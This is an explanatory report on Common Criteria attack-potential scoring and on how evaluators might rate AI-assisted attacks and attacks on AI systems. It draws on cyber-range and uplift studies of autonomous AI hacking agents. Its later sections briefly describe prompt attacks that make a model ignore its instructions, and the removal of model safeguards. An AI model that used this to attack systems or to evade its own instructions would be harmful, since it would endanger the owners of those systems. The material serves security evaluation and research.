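# Attack-potential scoring for attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems

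## What attack potential measures and how it is calculated

Attack potential measures the effort required to attack an IT product. A security evaluator assigns points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attack requires, then adds them up. Totals range from low, for attacks that nearly anyone could carry out, to high, for attacks that only a patient and well-equipped attacker could. The method comes from Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, and the total helps determine whether a product earns the certificate its maker has requested.

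### What a Common Criteria evaluation is

The product's maker, called the "developer" in the scheme, starts by writing a Security Target. This document describes the threats the product faces and lists the security functions the developer promises, such as preventing anyone from reading a secret key out of a chip. Developers in the same market often work from a shared template called a protection profile. The target of evaluation, or TOE, may be the whole product or only part of it. For example, a developer can submit a chip with its operating system and leave out the applications that will later run on it.

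An independent laboratory then checks the design documents, the developer's working practices and the TOE itself against the claims in the Security Target. A certification body, usually a government agency, supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC publish the criteria as ISO/IEC 15408 and the evaluators' methodology as ISO/IEC 18045. The nations that recognise one another's certificates publish the same material under the Common Criteria name. Their 2022 version was the first major revision since 2017, according to the foreword of Common Criteria (2022). The European Union's certification scheme, EUCC, also uses these criteria.

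One part of the evaluation is vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN), which has five levels. According to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the third edition of ISO/IEC 18045, it checks whether the TOE has flaws that somebody could exploit in the environment where it will be used. At AVA_VAN.1 the analysis is only a search of public sources for known weaknesses. AVA_VAN.2 adds an unstructured analysis, and at AVA_VAN.3 the evaluator follows up particular areas of concern in the design evidence. AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 require a planned examination of all of that evidence. The expected reading also grows, from security bulletins and mailing lists at the two lowest levels to conference papers and university theses from AVA_VAN.3 upwards. At every level the evaluator also attacks the TOE.

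A search like this often finds a weakness, because almost any product can be broken with enough time and money. Each AVA_VAN level therefore assumes an attacker of fixed strength, and the TOE passes if no attack within that attacker's reach succeeds. The two lowest levels assume a Basic attacker, AVA_VAN.3 an Enhanced-Basic one, AVA_VAN.4 a Moderate one and AVA_VAN.5 a High one. Without a limit on which attacks count, hardly any product would pass, and if each laboratory set its own limit, two certificates at the same level could mean quite different things.

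A product can be certified even if it has weaknesses that only a stronger attacker than the one assumed could exploit. Evaluators list these as "residual vulnerabilities" and need not test whether a stronger attacker could exploit them, according to *Scheme Note 22* (2022) from the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security. At AVA_VAN.2, for example, the evaluator reports residual vulnerabilities that take an Enhanced-Basic attacker to exploit and does not consider attacks that take a Moderate one. A certificate therefore covers only attackers up to a given strength, and it is only as reliable as the estimate of what those attackers can do. European law also links assurance to the attacker's strength, but in broader categories. *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, ties the "substantial"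 level of assurance to attackers with limited skills and resources, and the "high" level to attackers with significant skills and resources.

### The five factors and their points

The definitions and points below come from Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), or CEM:2022. Its core text has the same content as ISO/IEC 18045:2022, according to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025). The fourth edition of the ISO standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), appeared in May 2026. It revised the terminology and the evaluator's steps, and it changed the annex on vulnerability assessment from guidance ("informative") to part of the requirements ("normative"). An evaluator who works to the fourth edition should take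 the points from that edition's annex.

*Elapsed time* is the time from the first suspicion that a vulnerability exists to the end of the attack, including the development of the attack method.

*Expertise* means general knowledge of protocols, operating systems, cryptography or ways of attacking that type of product. A layman has no particular expertise. A proficient person knows how products of that type behave, and an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and hardware and the techniques for devising new attacks. The level "multiple experts" applies only when separate steps of the attack need expert skill in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. Several proficient people working together still count as proficient.

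*Knowledge of the TOE* covers what the attacker knows about the specific product, as distinct from general expertise. The points depend on how closely the developer guards that information. Public information is available to anyone, restricted information leaves the company only under a non-disclosure agreement, sensitive information stays within particular teams, and critical information is known to only a few individuals. A product with an open-source design can earn few points for this factor.

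*Window of opportunity* covers how long the attacker needs access to the TOE and how many samples of it the attack uses up. "Unlimited" means the attacker runs no risk of detection and has no trouble getting samples. "Easy" means less than a day and fewer than ten samples, "moderate" means less than a month and fewer than a hundred samples, and "difficult" means at least a month or at least a hundred samples. "None" means the attack cannot work, so it is not the top score. An example is an attack that takes two weeks when the owner changes the key every week.

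*Equipment* can be standard, specialised or bespoke. Standard equipment includes personal computers, downloads and simple scripts. Specialised equipment includes tools for measuring a chip's power consumption, or hundreds of PCs linked over the internet. Bespoke equipment is custom-made, very expensive or subject to controls on who can obtain it.

| Factor | Level | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | up to one day | 0 |
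| | up to one week | 1 |
| | up to two weeks | 2 |
| | up to one month | 4 |
| | up to two months | 7 |
| | up to three months | 10 |
| | up to four months | 13 |
| | up to five months | 15 |
| | up to six months | 17 |
| | more than six months | 19 |
| Expertise | layman | 0 |
| | proficient | 3 |
| | expert | 6 |
| | multiple experts | 8 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | public | 0 |
| | restricted | 3 |
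| | sensitive | 7 |
| | critical | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unnecessary or unlimited access | 0 |
| | easy | 1 |
| | moderate | 4 |
| | difficult | 10 |
| | none | attack not possible |
| Equipment | standard | 0 |
| | specialised | 4 |
| | bespoke | 7 |
| | multiple bespoke | 9 |

Evaluators may choose a value between two entries when a case falls near a boundary. For example, an attack that uses up twenty samples can score anything from 1 to 4 for window of opportunity. When an attack needs several kinds of knowledge or skill, normally only the highest level counts.

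The factors are not independent. ISO/IEC note that expertise or equipment can often substitute for time. They also note that an unskilled attacker usually gains little from good equipment, except when others have built attack tools that need little skill and distributed them freely.

### From the total to a verdict

The evaluator lists the attack scenarios, rates each one on paper and, where necessary, tests it. The evaluator then applies a second table to every scenario that succeeds.

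| Total | Attacker who can carry out the attack | AVA_VAN levels the TOE can still meet | AVA_VAN levels it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–9 | Basic | none | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none |

The labels refer to the attacker who *can* carry out the attack, so the TOE resists only the attacker one step down. In an example from CEM:2022, a developer claims AVA_VAN.5, but an attack rated at 21 points breaks the product. That attack takes a High attacker, so the product withstands only a Moderate one and the claim fails. One such attack is enough to defeat the claim, however many harder ones the product survives. Two weaknesses that look hard to exploit separately can also be easier to exploit together, and the evaluator has to lower the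 rating when they are.

Time carries more weight than any other factor. An attack that takes a layman seven months with public information, ordinary equipment and unlimited access scores 19, and a product that falls to it can still hold an AVA_VAN.3 certificate. If an expert can break the same product in a day with bespoke equipment, the attack scores 13 (6 for expertise and 7 for equipment), and the product can hold no more than AVA_VAN.2. The time scale is also very uneven. Shortening an attack from a week to a day removes only one point, but shortening it from six months to one removes 13, which is always enough to move it into a lower band unless the total was far above 25.

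These numbers do not come from data. ISO/IEC state that the values are "not mathematically proven" and that some technologies and environments may need different ones. The basic model's table also has no row for luck, but the evaluator can argue for a different rating if an attack depends on an unlikely coincidence.

Motivation has no row either, even though ISO/IEC define attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation. They explain that, except at the extremes, motivation can't be used to estimate the probability of an attack, and that the value of what the attacker wants is largely subjective. The developer takes motivation into account earlier, when considering who might want to attack the product and choosing an AVA_VAN level to match.

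### A worked rating: guessing a PIN

CEM:2022 includes one complete example, in which an attacker guesses another user's PIN at a terminal. Users choose their own PIN of four to six different digits, and runs such as 3456 are not allowed. Nobody controls physical access to the terminals or how long a person stays at one.

In the worst case the user has picked only four digits. With no repeats there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, and excluding the seven rising and seven falling runs leaves 5,026. The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong entry, but the count of failures resets after five minutes. An attacker who makes five attempts every five minutes therefore never triggers the lock and gets 60 attempts an hour. On average the attacker finds the PIN halfway through the list, after 2,513 attempts, or just under 42 hours.

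Forty-two hours is more than a day and less than a week, so elapsed time scores 1. Typing numbers takes no expertise, no inside knowledge and no equipment beyond the terminal, so those three factors each score 0.

The rating for window of opportunity is less clear. The example lists "easy" access and a total of 1, but "easy" adds a point, which would make the total 2. "Easy" also doesn't quite fit, because it means less than a day of access and this attacker needs almost two days. "Moderate" would bring the total to 5. The factors add up to the published total of 1 only if access is rated "unlimited", which matches the description of terminals that nobody watches.

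All three totals lie between 0 and 9, so a Basic attacker can carry out the attack and the TOE fails at every AVA_VAN level. The example's own conclusion, that the attack falls below Basic and has no rating, conflicts with the table of totals, where Basic starts at 0. That conclusion is probably left over from an older set of bands with an unrated range at the bottom.

If the developer responds by requiring six digits, there are 151,190 possible PINs, and the average search takes about 52 days of non-stop typing. That scores 7 for elapsed time. With unlimited access the total is also 7, so the rating is still Basic and the product still fails. But if the owner also has the terminals watched, so that a long stay risks detection, the attacker needs more than a month of risky access. Window of opportunity becomes "difficult", which adds 10 points and brings the total to 17, enough for AVA_VAN.3.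 A good part of a product's score can therefore depend on where it is installed. If the guards would certainly catch the attacker, window of opportunity is "none" and the attack is not counted.

### The smartcard table

Smartcard evaluators in the EUCC follow *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) instead of using the generic points. The document comes from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and builds on years of work by laboratories, card makers and certification bodies. The European Commission adopted an earlier version in January 2024. Version 2 was published in February 2025 with a notice that it would bind evaluators only once the Commission had added it to the EUCC regulation.

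The largest change is that the smartcard table scores an attack twice. *Identification* is the work of creating the attack, showing that it succeeds on the TOE, and writing a script that somebody else can follow step by step. *Exploitation* is the work of using the script to repeat the attack on another copy of the card, and the evaluator assumes that a different attacker does it. The table separates the two phases because whoever relies on the certificate wants to know how difficult the attack is once a script is on the internet, as well as how difficult it is to invent. The final score is the sum of the scores for both phases.

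| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | less than one hour | 0 | 0 |
| | less than one day | 1 | 3 |
| | less than one week | 2 | 4 |
| | less than one month | 3 | 6 |
| | more than one month | 5 | 8 |
| | more than four months (needs special justification) | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | layman | 0 | 0 |
| | proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | expert | 5 | 4 |
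| | multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | public | 0 | 0 |
| | restricted (non-disclosure agreement) | 2 | 2 |
| | sensitive (particular teams) | 4 | 3 |
| | critical (teams with a strict need to know) | 6 | 5 |
| | critical+ (a few individuals) | 9 | not practical |
| Access to the TOE | fewer than 10 samples | 0 | 0 |
| | fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | more than 100 | 3 | 6 |
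| Equipment | none | 0 | 0 |
| | standard | 1 | 2 |
| | specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples, or samples with known secrets | public or not required | 0 | – |
| | restricted | 2 | – |
| | sensitive | 5 | – |
| | critical | 9 | – |

For smartcards, the factor "access to the TOE" (target of evaluation) replaces "window of opportunity", because an attacker can buy cards and work on them at home for as long as necessary. The main limit is then the number of cards the attacker can get, and an attack that destroys most of the cards or rarely succeeds uses more of them.

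As a guide, equipment that costs up to €10,000 counts as standard, up to €200,000 as specialised, and anything above that as bespoke. ENISA lists a high-end graphics card as standard.

The last row is new. An open sample is a special version of the product on which the evaluator can run test software or turn off protections. A sample with known secrets is one whose key the evaluator already knows. These samples make the laboratory's work much faster, but a real attacker would first have to obtain one. The evaluator therefore rates the attack once with the sample, adding points for obtaining it, and once as an attacker would have to carry it out without the sample, and normally uses the lower total.

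Several factors also have an entry "not practical", and a single such entry makes the rating High whatever the other factors score. For access, the limit comes from a formula based on *n*, the number of products the developer expects to build. The limit for identification is the lower of 2,000 samples and *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²), and for exploitation it is the lower of 500 samples and *n*/(1 + (log *n*)³). With 20,000 cards, the limits are 1,025 and 248. Time has no fixed limit because the limit depends on what the attacker gains. A week-long attack is useless if the issuer deactivates a lost card's keys within days, but a year-long attack can still be worthwhile if the card holds a key that opens the whole system.

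The bands differ as well, and so does the meaning of the labels. They name the attacker the card *withstands*.

| Total, identification plus exploitation | Attacker the card withstands | Highest matching AVA_VAN level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–15 | no rating | none |
| 16–20 | Basic | 2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | 3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | 4 |
| 31 or more | High | 5 |

A total of 22 means that the attack requires an attacker with High attack potential in the generic system, but that the product withstands attackers with Enhanced-Basic attack potential in the smartcard system. A score can therefore be interpreted only if the table used is named.

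An invented attack illustrates the two columns. An attacker fires a laser at a chip as it checks a PIN, to make it skip the check. Finding the right spot and moment takes an expert three weeks, a laser workstation, eight cards and a data sheet that the maker releases only under a non-disclosure agreement. With the script, a proficient person can repeat the attack in an afternoon.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
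| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | three weeks: 3 | an afternoon: 3 |
| Expertise | expert: 5 | proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | restricted: 2 | in the script: 0 |
| Access to the TOE | eight cards: 0 | one card: 0 |
| Equipment | specialised: 3 | specialised: 4 |
| Open samples | not required: 0 | – |
| Sum | 13 | 9 |

The total is 22, so the card withstands an Enhanced-Basic attacker and can meet AVA_VAN.3. The generic table gives 4 + 6 + 3 + 0 + 4 = 17 for the same attack, which also corresponds to AVA_VAN.3. If the script were complete enough for a layman to follow, exploitation would score 2 points less, reducing the card's total from 22 to 20 and its level to AVA_VAN.2.

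Much of an attack-potential rating is estimated. Evaluators often judge the exploitation phase without carrying it out. They are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a card, so they extrapolate to attacks that would take longer. The developer can dispute the points, and the certification body decides if the two sides can't agree.

The assumption that the first attacker hands over everything is a worst case too. ENISA concedes that rival criminal groups would be unlikely to share their scripts. An attack's score can also change while the card stays the same. When a laboratory invents a new type of attack, the time and skill that went into inventing it count towards the score only until a date the certification body sets. After that date, evaluations treat the technique as known, and the same attack scores lower.

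Other industries adapt the table. Carmakers have a version for vehicles, and ISO/IEC 25959, a planned standard on information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection, is to include one for image recognition based on deep learning.

### Effort, severity and risk

Attack potential measures the effort and resources an attacker needs to carry out an attack. It doesn't include the harm to the victim, so the laser attack above scores 22 whether the card opens a gym locker or authorises bank transfers.

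The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score that usually accompanies a published software flaw measures its severity. An analyst records how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether exploiting it requires special conditions, privileges or a user's cooperation, and how badly it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns these answers into a score from 0 to 10. CVSS and attack potential both include ease of attack, but the CVSS base score has no term for how long the attack takes to develop, how much the equipment costs or how restricted the necessary information is. The scales also run in opposite directions, so a flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over a server in a minute scores near 10 in CVSS and near 0 in attack potential.

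A risk rating also needs the likelihood that somebody will attack and the size of the loss if they succeed. ETSI's *EN 304 617*, a draft European standard, describes the usual tool, a matrix of likelihood categories against loss categories. Attack potential can inform the likelihood, because fewer people can mount a difficult attack, but likelihood also depends on the target's value. A difficult attack may be nearly certain if the target is valuable enough. Before a Common Criteria evaluation, the developer carries out the risk assessment outside the scheme and uses the result to choose the AVA_VAN level. The evaluator then checks whether the TOE meets that level but does not assess whether the level was the right choice.

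### Attacks made with AI and attacks on AI

AI can enter a rating on the attacker's side or on the target's side, and the evaluator's problem differs accordingly.

In an AI-assisted attack, an AI system does part or all of the attacker's work. The target can be any product. ENISA already lists machine learning among the ways to recover a secret from a chip's power consumption. AI assistance doesn't change the TOE, the claims in its Security Target or what counts as a successful attack, but it makes the scoring uncertain. The table assigns 6 points to an attack that needs an expert, and it is unclear how many remain if a layman with a capable model can do the expert's part. The model might count as expertise, equipment or a saving of time, and an evaluator who enters it under more than one heading may count the same help twice. The closest thing to a precedent in the methodology is the remark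 about freely distributed tools that need little skill.

In an attack on a model, the target is a machine learning component, its training data or its outputs. The attacker doesn't have to use AI. For example, someone might use a printed sticker to try to make a camera misread a road sign. The scoring definitions were written for a different kind of product, so evaluators must interpret them before assigning points. They have to decide whether a model's parameters are restricted, sensitive or critical knowledge, and whether to treat ten thousand queries to an online service like ten thousand smartcard samples or like one long session at a terminal. It is also unclear what counts as success. A sticker that makes the camera misread the sign one time in ten may or may not violate a claim in the Security Target, and the generic table has no row for the probability that an attack succeeds.

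An attack can both use AI and target an AI system. For example, an attacker may use one language model to write prompts that make another ignore its instructions, or use AI to generate a fake face that gets past a face-recognition check. The evaluator then has to settle what access, inside knowledge and success mean for the model under attack before assessing how much of the remaining work the attacker's own model does.

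## Evidence on how much AI reduces an attacker's time and skill

The ideal evidence for scoring AI-assisted attacks would be a timed experiment in which laymen, proficient people and experts attack the same certified product, half of them with an AI system and half without. Researchers have so far done only parts of this. Some let an AI system attack a simulated network by itself and recorded the hours. Others compared AI systems with human experts on exercises that last minutes or hours, and two teams gave people an AI assistant and measured how much it helped. Most results concern elapsed time or expertise, and hardly any come from the kind of product that undergoes Common Criteria evaluation.

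### Simulated company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before and after release, builds simulated networks of computers, accounts and services, which it calls cyber ranges. A language model works through a range as an agent, issuing commands and using the output to choose its next step without human help. AISI caps each run at a set number of tokens, the short pieces of text developers use to measure and bill for a model's work.

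One of the earlier ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small company. The attacker must extract sensitive data from a protected database in 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The network has about 20 computers, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. A later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

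AISI had planted the weaknesses in The Last Ones, started the models inside the network and left it undefended. The figure of 20 hours for a human expert is also only an estimate. Even if it is right, it scores just 0 or 1 point for elapsed time in the generic table, so an AI system could hardly lower that score. The Last Ones is more useful as evidence on expertise, because the models did work that AISI would expect to require an expert.

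Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, has stronger defences and no planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is security software on individual computers (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The agent started out connected to the network but had no login credentials. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems and gave it no further guidance.

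| Model (all from OpenAI) | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | failed every run | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The headlines mostly quoted that run, but the median is more useful to an evaluator. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, at 95% confidence, though that rate would deter few attackers. A more serious limitation is that all the runs attacked the same network.

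These times nearly match what the Common Criteria methodology means by elapsed time, because each run included finding weaknesses and developing the attack, but they leave out the time to prepare the agent and its tools. They also don't show how much time the model saved. Measuring that would require timing skilled people attacking the same network. Some coverage instead compared the five hours with the five months that AISI spent on the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI spent those months building the range rather than attacking it.

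The evidence on expertise is stronger. AISI reported that both Astra models went beyond applying known techniques by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. Their work drew on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. The models did expert work by the Common Criteria definition, which includes knowing how to devise new attacks. This doesn't show that a layman could have obtained the same result with them, because AISI prepared the runs itself and did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

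Several conditions also made the attack easier than it would be on a real network. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so members of the public using the released versions should not expect the same help. A misconfigured router exposed internal services that the agent should have had to work to reach, which, as Thesis9 notes, effectively gave it a foothold from the start. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they worked badly with its virtual machines, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start with a foothold.

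Other conditions may have limited the models' performance. They had no internet access, and a small network without cloud services or real users offers fewer ways in, although it is also simpler to navigate. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and Zorz reports that AISI thinks bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could all improve on it.

For scoring, the most important omission is probably that no person or AI system investigated or responded to alerts at Zero Energy, although it had automated protection. A defender may end a 15-hour attack in its second hour, so the result provides almost no evidence about window of opportunity. It may also understate elapsed time, because an attacker who has to stay quiet may need to work more slowly.

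### How long a task AI can complete

Other research measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can finish by how long they take a human expert. If a model succeeds at a chosen rate on tasks that take an expert an hour, its "time horizon" at that rate is one hour. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses this measure for software engineering, and AISI uses it for cyber security.

AISI tests models on self-contained tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, with at most 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

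The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm. Lyptus put the time horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, at a 50% success rate with a budget of two million tokens. It also tested ten professional security experts for comparison. The three-hour figure isn't comparable with AISI's 16 minutes, because the required success rate is lower and the models are newer.

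Both groups found fast growth, but the estimates of its speed differ. The last column below converts each doubling time into annual growth.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lyptus, cyber tasks, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, as estimated in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, cyber tasks, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
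| AISI, cyber tasks since late 2024, as estimated in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, software tasks since late 2024, as calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they belong to a new, faster trend.

A model's time horizon indicates which tasks an attacker can hand over to it, but an evaluator can easily misread it as the time an attack takes. A model with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task in ten minutes or in ten hours. Elapsed time in a rating depends on how long the model takes, which the horizon doesn't measure.

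The tasks are also short compared with the scale that evaluators use. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, which scores 0 in the generic table, while the large scores are for attacks that last weeks or months. AISI can't extend its curve with the same tasks, because only six take eight hours or more, few of those have a measured human time, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Without the token cap, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

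The same exercises give some evidence about expertise, because AISI grades them by the experience they typically require. Of the 70 it uses for comparisons over time, 18 suit a technically minded person with little security experience, such as a data analyst. Another 25 suit someone with one to three years in cyber security, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 someone with more than ten. These grades resemble the steps from layman to expert in the attack-potential tables, but the tables define expertise by what a person knows, and a security professional with ten years' experience may know nothing about chips. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 slightly outperformed Mythos Preview on the isolated expert-level tasks, so models from more than one developer can complete some expert-level exercises.

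AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, matched Opus 4.6 at all four grades, four months after Opus 4.6 came out. Across exercises and ranges together, AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months. Safeguards on open models are easy to remove, and the models are cheap to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

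If the same lag applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, an open model would match it between March and June 2027. This is a rough guess, because AISI warns that its measurement doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the more recent jumps, and the lag was larger on the ranges than on the short exercises.

### People with and without AI help

How well a model performs alone doesn't show what a person could do with it. The most direct evidence on the expertise factor comes from *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026). It studies reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. An attacker often has to start with this when the product is closed.

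The 48 participants, 24 novices and 24 experts, each analysed two programs and wrote up how each one worked. For one program, chosen at random, the analysis software included a language model that could summarise functions, suggest names and point out possible vulnerabilities. Performance was the score for understanding divided by the time taken. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) later used the same measure to compare AI agents with people on the same programs.

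With the model's help, the novices' rate rose by about 98% and matched the experts'. The experts gained little, and some did worse because the model reported vulnerabilities that didn't exist. The model was most useful on standard algorithms, which participants recognised up to 2.4 times faster, and less useful on large or unfamiliar code.

On this task, the assistant removed the measured difference between novices and experts. But these novices were not laymen in the Common Criteria sense. Basque and colleagues looked for people who had already used language models for reverse engineering, and their recruits included students who had taken courses in malware analysis. The result therefore suggests that a beginner in the field can perform like an expert with the assistant, rather than that anyone can. Participants also reported their own level of expertise, could read the code but not run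 it, and did not have to build an attack. Recruitment took place in 2024 and 2025, so the assistant was also much weaker than the models AISI tested in November 2026.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that is closer to a complete attack. The 40 participants each had eight hours to carry out a penetration test, an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses, on identical copies of a simulated network. The researchers paired participants with similar penetration-testing experience, then randomly chose one member of each pair to be allowed an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code software running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Experts checked the reported weaknesses and scored each from 1 to 8 for severity. The researchers also tested the agent alone for comparison.

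| | People with AI | People without AI | AI agent alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Mean number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | no |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both the higher score and more findings. The extra cost was about 5% of each participant's fee of 1,000 yuan (roughly $150). The difference in how many people reached the internal network is probably the most relevant result for attack potential, since an evaluator asks whether an attack succeeds, not how many weaknesses it uncovers. The agent alone failed by that criterion. It scored higher than the average person with AI but stayed in the outer part of the network, partly because it kept working on one unproductive target. People who worked with the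 agent redirected it when it stalled.

The models in the Zero Energy result needed no such help from humans, but the two results come from different networks, models and budgets. The agent in the experiment had eight hours, about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's median time. What a human has to contribute evidently depends on the model, so an evaluator can't assume it is the same for another model.

Yu and colleagues fixed the time and measured the output, so nobody knows how long the unaided participants would have needed to get as far as those with AI. Because they paired people of similar experience, the comparison shows what AI adds at a given level of skill, but not whether a beginner with AI can replace an expert.

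Strong human skill still mattered. The highest score went to a participant without AI, and the unaided group made 16 findings that no AI user made, 11 of them in the two most severe classes. The AI users also tended to attack in the same way, with 12 of the 13 who reached the internal network getting in through the same application. Two of the three unaided participants who got in used a different route, which only one AI user tried, without success.

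### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw and then turn it into a working attack, and AI may not help equally with both. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

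*AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, reports that Anthropic tested its model Mythos Preview on vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times in several hundred attempts, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did so twice.

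An evaluator could misread the word "exploitation", which in the smartcard table means repeating a finished attack. Writing an exploit for a known flaw counts as *identification*, so the jump that Epoch AI found provides little evidence about the table's exploitation column.

Evidence on finding vulnerabilities is plentiful but harder to interpret. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some in decades-old code. That total doesn't show how much effort each one took, or how many an older model would have found with the same budget. Epoch AI's doubt is also about how much one model adds, and earlier AI systems were already finding flaws. In a US government competition in August 2025, seven teams' systems found 54 vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code in four hours, at an average cost of about $152 per task. A system from the company AISLE found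 all 12 of the vulnerabilities that the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced in January 2026.

OpenSSL is among the most heavily audited software, so it is a better stand-in for a hardened product than most test targets. But its source code is public, like Firefox's, while the maker of a certified smartcard usually keeps the design secret. Many attacks on smartcards also require laboratory equipment and physical access to the chip. Tests on open-source software therefore can't show how much AI would help someone attack a smartcard. Researchers have studied machine learning in physical attacks on chips for longer, but they use different methods and measures.

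CERT-EU built its own AI system for penetration testing from publicly available models, and reports that the system regularly finds exploitable flaws in real applications. Specialists in offensive security, AI, incident response and threat intelligence worked on it. This matters for scoring expertise, because a tool that makes an attack easy for its user may still have taken several experts to build. It also matters for scoring elapsed time, because the time a finished tool takes to run doesn't include the weeks spent building it.

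### Observed attacks and the forecast to 2028

Reports of real attacks, unlike tests, show that criminals have obtained such help and used it on targets that weren't set up for testing. Google reported in May 2026 that criminals had used AI on a previously unknown flaw. A month later, the governments of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance said that AI was already making intrusions more efficient, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026).

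FunkSec, a criminal group that briefly carried out more ransomware attacks than any other, is the case that bears most directly on expertise. CERT-EU cites an analysis by the security company Check Point, which judged that the group had limited technical ability and that AI had written much of its software. The group's success suggests that AI can make up for some missing skill, but it doesn't show how well protected the victims were. A criminal who needs only a few victims among thousands can skip every hardened target, whereas an evaluator has to rate an attack on one particular product.

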